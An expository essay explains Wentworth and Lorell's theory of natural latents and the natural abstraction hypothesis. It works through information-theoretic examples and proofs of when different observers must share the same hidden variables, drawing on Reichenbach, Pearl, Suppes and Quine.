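# Natural abstractions and minimal latent variables: concepts as the least information that makes data independent

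## What does it mean for a concept to be a hidden variable?

A latent variable, or hidden variable, is an unmeasured quantity that a statistician adds to a model to explain measured ones. Intelligence is the standard example. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a single hidden quantity would account for the pattern. One account of concept formation treats everyday concepts such as "tree", "dog" or "ball" as latent variables that explain why parts of someone's experience are correlated. On this account, a concept contains only the information needed to explain the correlation. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, and his collaborator David Lorell gave the account its best-known form, under the name "natural latents". The ideas behind it come from philosophy, statistics and information theory, and most of them are decades older.

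*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introductory essay on Wentworth and Lorell's work, explains why a ball counts as hidden even though anyone can look at one. The general concept of a ball is a set of approximate facts (balls are mostly round, they fly through the air in one piece, they bounce or roll when they land). A child uses this concept to predict what the next ball will do, but nobody sees it directly. The brain also has to infer each particular ball from the light and pressure that reach it, and it leaves out nearly everything about the ball's atoms. The light and pressure are the observables, and both the particular ball and the general concept are latent.

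### Probability and information

A random variable is a quantity whose value is uncertain, such as the result of a coin toss, and its distribution P(X) gives the probability of each value. A joint distribution P(X1, X2) gives the probability of each combination of values, so it fully describes how the two variables are statistically related. P(X2 | X1), read "the probability of X2 given X1", is the distribution of X2 for someone who knows X1. It equals P(X1, X2) divided by P(X1).

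Take a fair bit S, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two instruments each try to copy S, and each gets it wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Call the copies X1 and X2. An observer has only the copies, so these are the observables and S is the latent variable. Both copies are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree with probability 0.82. The joint distribution is:

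| | X2 = 0 | X2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| X1 = 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

If the copies had nothing to do with each other, every cell would hold 0.25.

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a variable, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x)

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Each copy on its own is as likely to be 0 as 1, so H(X1) and H(X2) are both 1 bit. Two unrelated copies would have a joint entropy of 2 bits, but the entropy of the table above is only 1.68 bits. The missing 0.32 bits are the mutual information:

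I(X1;X2) = H(X1) + H(X2) − H(X1, X2)

This is the average amount by which learning one variable lowers the uncertainty about the other, and it is the same in both directions. What remains after learning is the conditional entropy:

H(X2 | X1) = H(X1, X2) − H(X1)

Here that comes to 0.68 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent, meaning P(x1, x2) = P(x1) P(x2) for every pair of values.

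Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one distribution Q stands in for another distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log2 [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Mutual information is the special case where P is the true joint distribution and Q treats the copies as independent. Here Q puts 0.25 in each cell, so the divergence is 0.82 × log2(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 × log2(0.09/0.25) = 0.585 − 0.265 = 0.32 bits, which matches the mutual information. Mutual information is therefore also the average number of extra bits needed when the code wrongly assumes independence. This second interpretation is the useful one for latent variables that make the data only approximately independent.

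Now suppose the observer learns that S = 0. The probabilities of the four cells become 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and these are just the products of 0.9 and 0.1. The copies have become independent. The same happens for S = 1, with the two values swapped. In general, X1 and X2 are conditionally independent given S if

P(x1, x2 | s) = P(x1 | s) P(x2 | s)

for all values, and the bits they still share once the observer knows S are the conditional mutual information:

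I(X1;X2 | S) = H(X1 | S) + H(X2 | S) − H(X1, X2 | S)

In the example, the mutual information between X1 and X2 given S is 0.469 + 0.469 − 0.938 = 0, so S accounts for all 0.32 bits that X1 and X2 share. If someone doesn't know S, seeing X1 = 1 raises their probability that X2 = 1 from 0.5 to 0.82. Once they know that S = 1, the probability is 0.9 whatever the value of X1.

A latent variable with this property is a mediator. For any number of observables, and with the Greek letter Λ (lambda) for the latent variable, the condition is

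P(X1, …, Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × … × P(Xn | Λ)

Not every third variable makes two others independent, and knowing some third variables increases the information the two share. For example, the results of two separate fair coin tosses share 0 bits of information. Once we know whether the coins match, either result determines the other, so they share 1 bit.

### From common causes to categories

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made the independence condition part of a theory of causes in *The Direction of Time* (1956). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains the theory. According to Reichenbach, if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier common cause. This cause makes each event more likely and "screens off" one from the other, meaning that the events are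 independent given the cause and also given its absence.

His example is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's numbers, the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with 2.9% if the illnesses were independent. Once we know whether the food was tainted, the illnesses are independent: both actors are ill on 64% of nights with tainted food (0.8 × 0.8) and on 1% of other nights (0.1 × 0.1). When both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88%. The correlation is evidence for a common cause of this type, though on a given night both actors may have fallen ill for separate reasons.

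According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, a common cause does not always screen off its effects, and whatever screens them off is not always a common cause. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it does. Starting the process causes both, but once it has started they occur together with probability 0.8, rather than the 0.64 that independence would require. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. The account of concepts needs only the probabilistic half of Reichenbach's idea. A latent variable has to make the observables independent, but it need not have caused them.

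A concept can also fail to screen off correlations because it is too coarse. If a common cause has many possible values, lumping them into two groups will usually leave some correlations, because the differences within each group still affect the data.

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld had already applied the condition to questionnaires. According to the encyclopedia article *Latent Structure*, he introduced the term "latent structure model" in 1950, though models with unobserved variables go back at least to Cournot in 1838. Suppose people answer 50 yes-or-no questions. Lazarsfeld's model sorts them into a few latent classes and assumes that the answers are independent within each class, which he called local independence. A full joint distribution over the 50 answers takes about 1.1 quadrillion numbers to specify. Lazarsfeld's model with four classes takes 203, of which 200 are the probabilities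 of a yes to each question in each class and three give the sizes of the classes.

In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, Judea Pearl (1986) thought that people look for hidden causes so persistently for computational reasons. If you ask several people in the street for the time, their answers will nearly match. We explain this by supposing that each person keeps to a standard time, not that they influence one another. This replaces the many relations among the answers with one simple relation between each answer and the standard time. Pearl compares the hidden variable to an orchestra conductor, who spares the players from coordinating with each other directly. Diseases play the same role for symptoms. When two symptoms still influence each other given the disease, he observes, doctors name the interaction, for example as a "complication", and treat it as another hidden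 variable. Pearl calls conditional independence "a mental construct that we actively create".

One hidden variable is often too few. A model with one hidden bit and n two-valued observables has 2n + 1 adjustable numbers, while a full joint distribution over the observables has 2^n − 1. Pearl thought that real distributions over more than three observables would seldom fit such a model, so he arranged several hidden variables in a tree. For the two noisy copies, X1 and X2, the model has five adjustable numbers but the joint distribution fixes only three, so S is one of many hidden bits that would make the copies independent.

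In *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) applied the idea to the meaning of words. He begins with two whole numbers, X from 1 to 8 and Y from 1 to 4, whose only connection is that both are even or both are odd. X has 3 bits of entropy, Y has 2, and the pair has 4, so they share 1 bit, which is whether the numbers are even. Once that bit is known, X and Y are independent. An observer can determine the hidden variable from either number without error, whereas a single noisy copy of S leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about S. This difference matters when choosing between mediators.

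Speaking a language, having two arms and ten fingers, wearing clothes, being vulnerable to hemlock and having red blood are all evidence for one another. Yudkowsky suggests that the class "human" screens these features off, meaning that once we know something is human, they are no longer evidence for one another. For example, a person who has lost a finger is no more likely than anyone else to go without clothes. Statisticians call a model of this form naive Bayes, and Yudkowsky grants that its independence assumption is usually not quite true. Among humans, height is still evidence about speech, because very small people tend to be children, and children know fewer words. A better model would add age as a second hidden variable.

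Wentworth, who has written about abstraction since 2020, came to the subject from biology and finance. In AXRP's 2022 podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he says that biologists describe the bacterium E. coli as collecting information and keeping a model of its surroundings, but their equations for it describe only quantities that change over time. He wanted a way to get from the equations to the model, both for bacteria and for markets and neural networks. He treats abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured, separate from how a mind organises itself. If minds come to mirror that structure, that needs its own explanation.

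That seems to put him at odds with Pearl, who thinks people make up hidden variables. I would not put much weight on the disagreement, because one could reply on Pearl's behalf that even if people can invent any variable they like, the data still determine whether it makes the observables independent.

Wentworth imagines an observer who can learn the joint distribution of the observables to any precision, but who is free to choose the latent variables she uses to describe it. Suppose the observables X1, …, Xn are individual trees. What she learns from some trees applies to the rest through general facts about trees, and given those facts the individual trees should be independent. A variable that makes the observables independent in this way is a mediator. Wentworth then asks whether one mediator is minimal, meaning that every other mediator contains all its information about the trees. Natural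 latents, which he developed with Lorell, are mediators that one can also work out from each observable alone. Their usual example is the temperature of a gas. Wentworth admits that "tree" does not fit perfectly, since two oaks have more in common than general facts about trees would explain.

The observer is Bayesian, meaning she holds probabilities and updates them on evidence. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* defends this choice as a description of behaviour, without claiming that brains contain probability tables. Humans are far from optimal reasoners, but the essay argues that a probabilistic model should fit a mind better the more selection pressure that mind has been under. The mathematics does not depend on this conjecture.

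### The argument from language learning

Wentworth uses a counting argument to claim that children must already have most of a concept when they learn the word for it. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^(8,000,000) possible images, a number about 2.4 million digits long. A rule for answering "does this image contain an apple?" assigns yes or no to each of them, so picking out one rule by brute force takes 2^(8,000,000) bits, one for every image. Toddlers recognise apples after one to three examples, which would settle at most three of those answers.

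The child therefore forms the category almost entirely before hearing the word for it, using whatever she was born with and whatever she learns by observing the world without labels, which machine learning calls unsupervised learning. The word then attaches to that existing category. Wentworth adds that people can usually tell what another person's words refer to, so this process must lead different people to roughly the same set of possible meanings. Dogs and neural networks can also learn categories from far fewer than 2^(8,000,000) examples, though they generally need more than a child does.

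In the comments on the argument, readers replied that, by this way of counting, nearly all the information needed to pick out a rule comes from inductive bias, the assumptions a learner starts with before it has any data. One reader noted that a network with a trillion 64-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(64 trillion) different rules, out of 2^(2^(8,000,000)) possible ones. Choosing the network therefore supplies all but 64 trillion of the required bits before training begins.

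Another reader asked whether the many unlabelled images a toddler sees should count for something. Wentworth agreed that they should, in two ways. The child learns the general structure of the world from them, and a minimal latent is supposed to summarise such observations. They can also teach her, if she isn't born assuming it, that most kinds of thing, such as apples, are absent from most images. So when a parent says "apple" with an apple in view, the word could mean only a few things.

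The bound is correct, and experience provides far too little information to meet it. A child who took in ten such images a second for two years would receive about 5 × 10^15 bits, vastly fewer than 2^(8,000,000). But the bound assumes a learner who considers every assignment of yes and no equally likely, including those that give opposite answers for two pictures of the same apple that differ in one pixel. Almost any assumption of regularity rules out almost all of these assignments. A great many sensible ones remain, and experience may well determine most of the choice among them.

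The argument establishes that the labelled examples contribute very little to forming the category. It does not establish how much of the rest comes from inborn assumptions and how much from observation, or what form the category took before the child learned the word. A child who grouped things by overall resemblance could learn "apple" just as fast, with no variable in her head that makes anything independent.

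### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The language-learning argument leads to a weak form of what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of the system.
- **Match with human concepts.** These small summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use.
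- **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds, built in different ways, will learn to use approximately the same summaries.

All three claims are empirical. The argument from toddlers bears mainly on convergence among people. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that people also have similar brains, surroundings and upbringings, and leaves open how far their agreement extends to other kinds of mind. Convergence also doesn't mean that all minds share concepts from the start. Visitors from another planet might arrive without our concepts, but under the hypothesis they would acquire some of them by observing the same things with similar senses.

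The mathematical account is separate from the hypothesis. It takes a set of observables and their joint distribution as given, and proves what follows if a latent variable meets certain conditions. Those theorems could all be true even if such variables were rare, or if people sorted things by usefulness and ignored independence. Minds might also converge on the same concepts for reasons unrelated to mediators, so experiments on people and trained networks test the hypothesis but not the theorems. The mathematics also assumes that someone has already decided which pieces of experience are the trees before asking what makes the trees independent. Wentworth leaves that decision to a clustering step done alongside the search for the latent variable.

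## Why is it not enough that the variable makes the data independent?

Every set of data has a mediator, because the complete list Λ = (X1, …, Xn) is one. Someone who knows the list has no uncertainty left about any observable, so no observable can be evidence about another. With this Λ, the concept "tree" would consist of every fact about every tree. With two observables, X1 alone is also a mediator. Someone who already knows X1 learns nothing about X2 from being told X1 again, so I(X1;X2 | X1) = 0 for any joint distribution.

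Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that, for any number n of two-valued observables, a hidden variable that makes them independent exists if and only if they have a joint distribution. If the hidden variable exists, averaging over its values gives the joint distribution. If the joint distribution exists, they construct a hidden variable with a separate value for each of the 2^n possible combinations of observations. Each value fixes every observable, so the observables are automatically independent given that value. They add that the artificial character of this variable "severely limits its scientific interest". Suppes, de Barros and Oas (1996), in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*, also state the theorem for continuous observables and call the construction "purely mathematical".

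The theorem matters in quantum mechanics, where physicists may know how each pair of quantities is correlated even though no joint distribution fits all the pairs. Suppose X, Y and Z are each 1 or −1, with averages of zero, and that the products XY, YZ and XZ each average −1/2. In any triple at least two values match, so the three products add up to 3 or −1, and the average of their sum can't be below −1. But the given averages add up to −1.5, so no joint distribution exists, and therefore no hidden variable does either. Wentworth's observer starts from a joint distribution, so some mediator always exists for her.

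A mediator may not exist if it must meet a further requirement. Suppes and colleagues consider two observables, X and Y, with values 1 and −1, whose joint distribution stays the same when they are swapped. They require X and Y to have the same expected value m given each value of the hidden variable. Such a mediator exists only if the correlation is not negative, because with such a mediator the average of XY equals the average of m², which is never less than the square of the average of m.

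### Choosing among mediators

Several different variables are mediators for the two noisy copies of the fair bit S. S is one, and so are X1 and the pair (X1, X2). A fourth, W, has three possible values. With probability 0.64, both instruments work and report the same fair bit, and W is that bit. With probability 0.36, both are broken and each reports its own coin toss, and W is "broken". The copies then agree on 1 with probability 0.32 + 0.09 = 0.41, and likewise on 0, while each kind of disagreement has probability 0.09. S produces the same probabilities, so no number of observations of the copies could distinguish the two explanations.

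| Mediator | Information about the copies, in bits |
|---|---|
| S | 0.74 |
| W | 0.96 |
| X1 alone | 1.00 |
| The pair (X1, X2) | 1.68 |

Many other hidden variables also reproduce the table, such as a bit that the first instrument miscopies with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.144.

Wentworth gave an exact definition of the minimal latent in 2022. Write Λ* for it and X for all the observables together. Λ* must be a mediator, and for every other mediator Λ it must satisfy

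I(Λ*; X | Λ) = 0

So someone who already knows Λ learns nothing more about the observables from Λ*. Wentworth also excludes irrelevant information, such as a coin toss unrelated to the trees.

A latent variable exists only as part of someone's model. If one observer describes the trees with P(Λ*) and P(Xi | Λ*), and another with P(Λ) and P(Xi | Λ), the trees don't determine how Λ* and Λ are related. The definition therefore requires that there be at least one joint distribution over Λ*, Λ and the observables that agrees with both models and satisfies the equation.

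One variable can carry more bits than another without containing it. S carries the fewest bits of the four mediators in the table, but X1 does not contain S. An observer who sees X1 = 1 gives S = 1 a probability of 0.9. If she then sees X2 = 1, the probability rises to 0.99, and if she sees X2 = 0, it falls to 0.5. X2 changes the probability even after she knows X1, so S must hold information about X2 that X1 lacks.

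### The argument from rival mediators

Suppose that two observables have a minimal latent Λ*. X1 is a mediator, so it must contain all the information in Λ* about the pair. To someone who knows X1, then, X2 adds nothing about Λ*. X2 is also a mediator, so to someone who knows X2, X1 adds nothing either. For any values x1 and x2 that can occur together,

P(Λ* | x1) = P(Λ* | x1, x2) = P(Λ* | x2)

Each observable alone therefore gives as much information about Λ* as both do together. This property isn't stated in the definition of a minimal latent, but it follows from the definition because the trivial mediators are among the variables Λ* is compared with.

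In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make the stronger requirement that every other mediator determine Λ* completely. Since X1 and X2 are themselves mediators, H(Λ* | X1) = 0 and H(Λ* | X2) = 0, so an observer can compute Λ* from either observable without error. This is the redundancy condition, and a variable that meets it is a "redund". Their example is the colour of a bicycle, which one can read off any small patch in a picture of it. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. Conversely, every mediator determines any variable that is both, and their theorem about agreement between observers depends on this.

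For the noisy copies, S would not be minimal even if we excluded X1 and X2 as rivals. One could argue for excluding them because a single copy is an absurd candidate for a concept covering both, and a minimal latent shouldn't have to fit inside it. But W treats the copies alike, and it does not contain S. Suppose S gave information about the copies only through W. Given S = 1, each copy is 1 with probability 0.9. The three values of W make that probability 0, 0.5 or 1, so knowing only that S = 1 would leave W uncertain. That uncertainty would make the copies correlated given S, but they are independent given S, so W cannot contain S.

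### More than two observables

With three or more observables, X1 is usually no longer a mediator, because knowing one tree doesn't make the others independent. But the full data set with any one observable left out is always a mediator. If you know every tree except the fifth, only the fifth is uncertain, so it has nothing to be correlated with. The argument therefore shows only that Λ* must be recoverable from the rest of the data when any one observable is left out, which is weak redundancy.

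In a 2024 essay, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, Wentworth and Lorell contrast this with strong redundancy, where any one observable is enough. If someone rolls a biased die 1,000 times, any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000, but a single roll gives a very poor one. In a bucket of water at equilibrium, however, a thermometer placed anywhere gives the temperature of the whole bucket.

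Weak redundancy can hold for variables that summarise nothing. Take two fair coin tosses, and let the third observable be whether they match. Any two of the three determine the remaining one, so the full data set is both a mediator and weakly redundant. Every other mediator must also determine all three observables. If the observables are independent given some value of Λ, their joint entropy given that value equals the sum of their separate entropies. But the first two determine the third, so the third adds nothing to the joint entropy and its own entropy must be zero. The same reasoning applies to the other two, so the minimal latent is the whole data set. Under strong redundancy, this example has no natural latent, because no single observable carries any information about another.

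Weak redundancy also lets in information that only two observables share. Two trees grown from cuttings of the same parent have the same genome. If an observer discards either tree, she can still read the genome from the other, so that genome would count as part of the concept "tree".

The usual remedy is to group the observables. If X1 is the first 500 rolls of the die and X2 the last 500, either half gives roughly the same estimate of the bias, and the argument for two observables applies again.

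### When an exact natural latent exists

If Λ is a natural latent of two observables, some functions f1 and f2 satisfy

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

with probability 1. Wentworth and Lorell call this a deterministic constraint: whatever else varies, the two computed values always match. Since Λ is also a mediator, the observables must be independent given the matching value. Conversely, if the observables are independent given the value of such a constraint, that value is a mediator, and an observer can compute it from either of them. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint.

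A shared bit with private noise meets the criterion. Let B, N1 and N2 be independent fair bits, and let X1 = (B, N1) and X2 = (B, N2). With B written first, the joint distribution is:

| | X2 = 00 | X2 = 01 | X2 = 10 | X2 = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 00 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 01 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| X1 = 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Both functions return the first digit. The observables share 1 bit of information, B, and are independent given B. Yudkowsky's two numbers, which are both even or both odd, have the same structure, with parity in place of B.

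In an earlier essay, *A Correspondence Theorem*, Wentworth proved that a pair of observables has a minimal latent only if its table has this block structure. His proof covers the looser definition, in which rivals need only contain the information that Λ* carries about the observables. The main step considers two values of X2, a and b, that can each occur with the same value of X1. By the equation from the rival-mediator argument, a and b give the same probabilities for Λ*. Since Λ* is a mediator, X2 is evidence about X1 only through Λ*, so a and b also give the same probabilities for X1. Any two columns of the table are therefore either proportional to each other or nonzero in entirely different rows. Sorting the rows and columns produces separate blocks, and the observables are independent within each block. The functions f1 and f2 indicate which block the observables are in.

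The noisy copies fail this test because all four combinations can occur. The combination (0, 0) requires f1(0) = f2(0), (0, 1) requires f1(0) = f2(1), and (1, 0) requires f1(1) = f2(0). All four values are therefore equal, so Λ is a constant. A constant is a mediator only if the observables are independent, and these share 0.32 bits. The same reasoning applies to any joint distribution without zeros, because its table is a single block, so such a distribution has an exact natural latent only if its observables are already independent. Wentworth concedes that in some sense "most" distributions have no minimal latent.

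This makes the exact criterion fragile. Suppose the second instrument in the shared-bit example misreads B once in a million trials. Every cell of the table becomes positive and there is no longer an exact natural latent, even though X2 leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about B. Everyday concepts have far more exceptions than that. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate, and their theorems allow for error.

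*A Correspondence Theorem* offers two ways to apply the exact result more widely. The first is to apply it to only parts of the observables. Suppose each observable contains B and one of the noisy copies. B no longer explains everything the observables share, so the full observables have no natural latent. But B is still a natural latent of the parts that contain it. Wentworth thinks this covers much of physics, since most physical equations are deterministic constraints.

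The second way is to bundle many weak observables together. A few gas particles give only a rough estimate of temperature, but two large groups of them give almost the same precise estimate. Likewise, two single noisy copies of S disagree 18% of the time. If each observable is instead a bundle of nine copies, the majority in a bundle is wrong about once in 1,100 trials, and the majorities of two bundles disagree about once in 560. The table still has no zeros, so the constraint is only approximate, but larger bundles can bring it arbitrarily close to exact.

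### Weakening the condition for large systems

In 2022 Wentworth tried to save the minimal latent by relaxing mediation in systems with infinitely many observables. Given Λ, any finite set of observables must share less than a small number of bits, ε, with all but finitely many of the others. This allows exceptions to independence, such as a few trees that are unusually alike.

The relaxed condition also allows more variables to count as mediators. An observer can now discard any finite set of observables and use all the rest as her mediator, so Λ* must be recoverable from whatever remains. The genome of the two cuttings is therefore not part of the concept "tree", because an observer can discard both trees at once.

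In an endless row of instruments, each copies its neighbour's bit and gets it wrong with probability 0.1. Neighbours share 0.53 bits, instruments ten places apart share 0.008 bits, and instruments twenty places apart share about 0.0001 bits. The row has no minimal latent under strict mediation, because neighbours share information that the row as a whole does not preserve. Under the relaxed condition, a constant is the minimal latent, because each instrument is noticeably correlated with only finitely many others. If the instruments also pass along a second bit without errors, that second bit is the minimal latent.

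Wentworth's general result of this kind is the Telephone Theorem, from *Information at a Distance Is Mediated by Deterministic Constraints*. Information passing through many successive layers is eventually lost unless nearly all of them conserve it almost perfectly. He used the theorem to argue that the relaxed condition works in any system where each observable interacts directly with only a limited number of neighbours. Information that reaches infinitely many observables has to travel a long way, so it must be highly redundant and already part of Λ*. The remaining information can correlate an observable with only finitely many others.

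This argument is less secure than the proof for two observables. It relies on *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, which aims for "physics-level rigor" and warns that its proofs about infinite limits probably contain subtle errors. Wentworth expected that mathematicians could fix them. He also conjectured that large systems have a minimal latent even when their observables interact with unlimited numbers of others, and that this latent always coincides with the highly redundant information. He didn't have even a sketch of a proof for the first conjecture, and he invited others to prove the second.

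The relaxation also removes from "tree" only the facts about groups with finitely many members. If a forest contains infinitely many oaks, whatever they have in common survives the loss of any finite number of trees, so the facts about oaks remain in the concept. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell went back to strict mediation with a finite number of observables, though they allow both mediation and redundancy to hold approximately. They advise grouping the data into a few large chunks.

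## When must two observers arrive at the same variable?

Two observers can make exactly the same predictions using different hidden variables. One might explain the two noisy copies with S, and the other with W, the three-valued variable that allows for broken instruments. However many readings they take, they can't tell who is right, and neither can work out the other's variable from her own.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine generalized this problem in *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975), which considers theories that agree on every possible observation but differ about what lies behind the observations. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine which theory is true.

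Quine also made a related claim about language. According to the essay *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he thought two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are ever observed to say and still translate the same sentence in ways that aren't equivalent. He concluded that the sentence has no single fixed meaning. He called the opposite view the "museum myth", in which meanings are the exhibits, words are the labels, and switching languages only changes the labels.

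Wentworth and Lorell accept that models can differ internally while making the same predictions. They ask whether some latent variables must still appear, in some form, in every model that makes those predictions. They have in mind the models of people from different cultures, of people and AI systems, and of scientists whose theories are a century apart.

### Alice and Bob

Their set-up has two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob. Each has a model that gives probabilities to two observables, X1 and X2, together with a latent variable of the agent's own, ΛA for Alice and ΛB for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions:

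1. Alice and Bob give X1 and X2 the same joint distribution, so they make the same predictions about them.
2. They divide the data into X1 and X2 in the same way.
3. Each agent's latent is a mediator between X1 and X2 in that agent's own model.

The agents need to agree only about X1 and X2. These two observables are usually separate in space or time, such as the gas at either end of a container, but the theorems hold for any division the agents share. How they come to share one is a separate problem. Mediation is a property of the agents' models and need not correspond to anything in the world, so the theorems still connect Alice's and Bob's latents if both make the same mistaken predictions.

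Alice wants to know whether Bob's latent determines hers. She knows that his model meets the three assumptions, but she doesn't know which mediator he uses, so she needs an answer that holds for every mediator he could be using.

### Any mediator determines any redund

A redund is a variable that an observer can work out from each observable alone. By Theorem 1, if Λ is a mediator and Λ' is a redund over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ'.

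The exact case has a short proof. Since Λ' is a redund, Λ' = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Given any value of Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So for each value of Λ, Λ' has only one possible value.

Yudkowsky's two numbers are either both odd or both even, so their parity is a redund. Bob's mediator might be the first number, a list of both numbers, or something much stranger, but it will always determine the parity. The essay *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe that is the only connection between the two observables, so anything present at both ends must have gone through it.

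Since the interesting cases are approximate, the theorem has to allow for errors. The mediation error is I(X1;X2 | Λ), and the redundancy errors are H(Λ' | X1) and H(Λ' | X2). Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate theorem with diagrams. The shorter proof below uses only the standard rules for entropy, and was posted by a reader of LessWrong, the online forum where they publish much of their work.

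The uncertainty about Λ' given Λ consists of the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain:

H(Λ' | Λ) = I(Λ';X1 | Λ) + H(Λ' | Λ, X1)

Extra knowledge never increases entropy on average, so dropping Λ from the last term can only make the term larger:

H(Λ' | Λ) ≤ I(Λ';X1 | Λ) + H(Λ' | X1)

The last term is now a redundancy error. The term before it is the information that Λ' and X1 share given Λ. X1 shares at least as much with Λ' and X2 together as with Λ' alone, and we can split what it shares with both into two parts:

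I(Λ';X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2 | Λ) + I(Λ';X1 | Λ, X2)

X1 can't provide more information about Λ' than there is uncertainty about Λ', so the last term is at most H(Λ' | Λ, X2). That in turn is at most H(Λ' | X2), which gives

I(Λ';X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2 | Λ) + H(Λ' | X2)

Combining the two inequalities gives the theorem:

H(Λ' | Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2 | Λ) + H(Λ' | X1) + H(Λ' | X2)

So Λ determines Λ' to within the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. If each redundancy error is at most ε_red, the total is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. The paper states the theorem in this form.

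Each term on the right-hand side involves only one agent's latent. If Λ is Bob's and Λ' is Alice's, his model determines the mediation error and hers determines the redundancy errors. The two models don't determine how the latents are related, but the bound holds for every joint distribution that agrees with both.

The proof also uses only two observables, however many there are. Λ' must be recoverable from each of the two, and we can choose the pair that gives the smallest error. One observable isn't enough. If Λ' is X1 itself, then X1 determines it perfectly, but X1 is a noisy copy of the mediator S, and knowing S still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

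Wentworth and Lorell use Bayes nets, diagrams whose arrows show which variables each variable depends on directly. Each diagram splits the joint distribution into factors, and its error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the product of those factors. The diagram for mediation is X1 ← Λ → X2, and its error is I(X1;X2 | Λ). To say that X1 determines Λ', they draw Λ' ← X1 → Λ', with two copies of Λ'. This diagram is exact only if Λ' is independent of itself given X1, and its error is H(Λ' | X1).

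Their main tool is the Dangly Bit Lemma. If X determines Y to within ε bits, they can attach an extra copy of Y to X in any other diagram, and this adds at most ε bits to that diagram's error. They start from the mediation diagram and attach a copy of Λ' at each end:

Λ' ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ'

The total error is at most the sum of the same three terms as before. Deleting X1 and X2 can't increase the error, and the diagram that remains is Λ' ← Λ → Λ', which means Λ determines Λ'.

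For this theorem, the diagrams give the same bound as the algebra and take longer to set up. But the rules for combining diagrams and adding up their errors work for any network of variables, so the diagrams are still useful when the structure is more complicated than one latent between two observables.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so it can take either role in Theorem 1. Because it is a redund, every other mediator determines it and therefore contains at least as much information. This makes the natural latent the smallest mediator.

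A redund that is also a mediator determines every other redund, so it is the largest variable that an observer can work out from each observable alone. In the shared-bit example, where X1 = (B, N1) and X2 = (B, N2), if something computed from X1 always matches something computed from X2, both are functions of B.

It follows that any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, they draw the same distinctions, though they may label the values differently. For example, Alice might write 0 and 1 where Bob writes "even" and "odd". If their latents are only approximately natural, each leaves a little uncertainty about the other, which Theorem 1 bounds in both directions.

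Wentworth and Lorell also see the corollaries as a reason to expect different minds to converge. A system that has to predict one observable from another, but can pass only a little information from input to prediction, should tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system that has to cope with unreliable inputs should tend to track the information that every input carries, which leads to the largest redund. Wentworth and Lorell offer both arguments as intuitions, and neither follows from the theorems. Bob could remember every reading he has taken and never compute the summary. His memory would still determine Alice's natural latent, but it would be odd to conclude that he had her concept.

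### What the guarantee covers

Theorem 1 shows that Bob's latent determines Alice's if hers is natural. Theorem 2 shows that if Alice's mediator isn't natural, Bob could use some mediator that doesn't determine it. The proof reuses the rival-mediator argument. Bob could use X1 or X2 as his mediator, and any latent that each of these determines is a redund. In the approximate version, if every mediator determines Alice's latent to within ε bits, then so do X1 and X2, and her redundancy errors are at most ε.

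Theorem 2 needs the assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator. Otherwise she could use a constant, which every variable determines but which explains none of the dependence among the data.

The guarantee is demanding because it has to hold for every mediator that Bob might use. If Alice uses S for a single pair of noisy copies, she has no guarantee, though Bob may happen to use S as well, and then they can translate without trouble. Theorem 2 therefore allows people to share latents that aren't natural, but it implies that the reason must be something beyond their common predictions, such as similar brains, similar upbringings or a conversation about what they mean.

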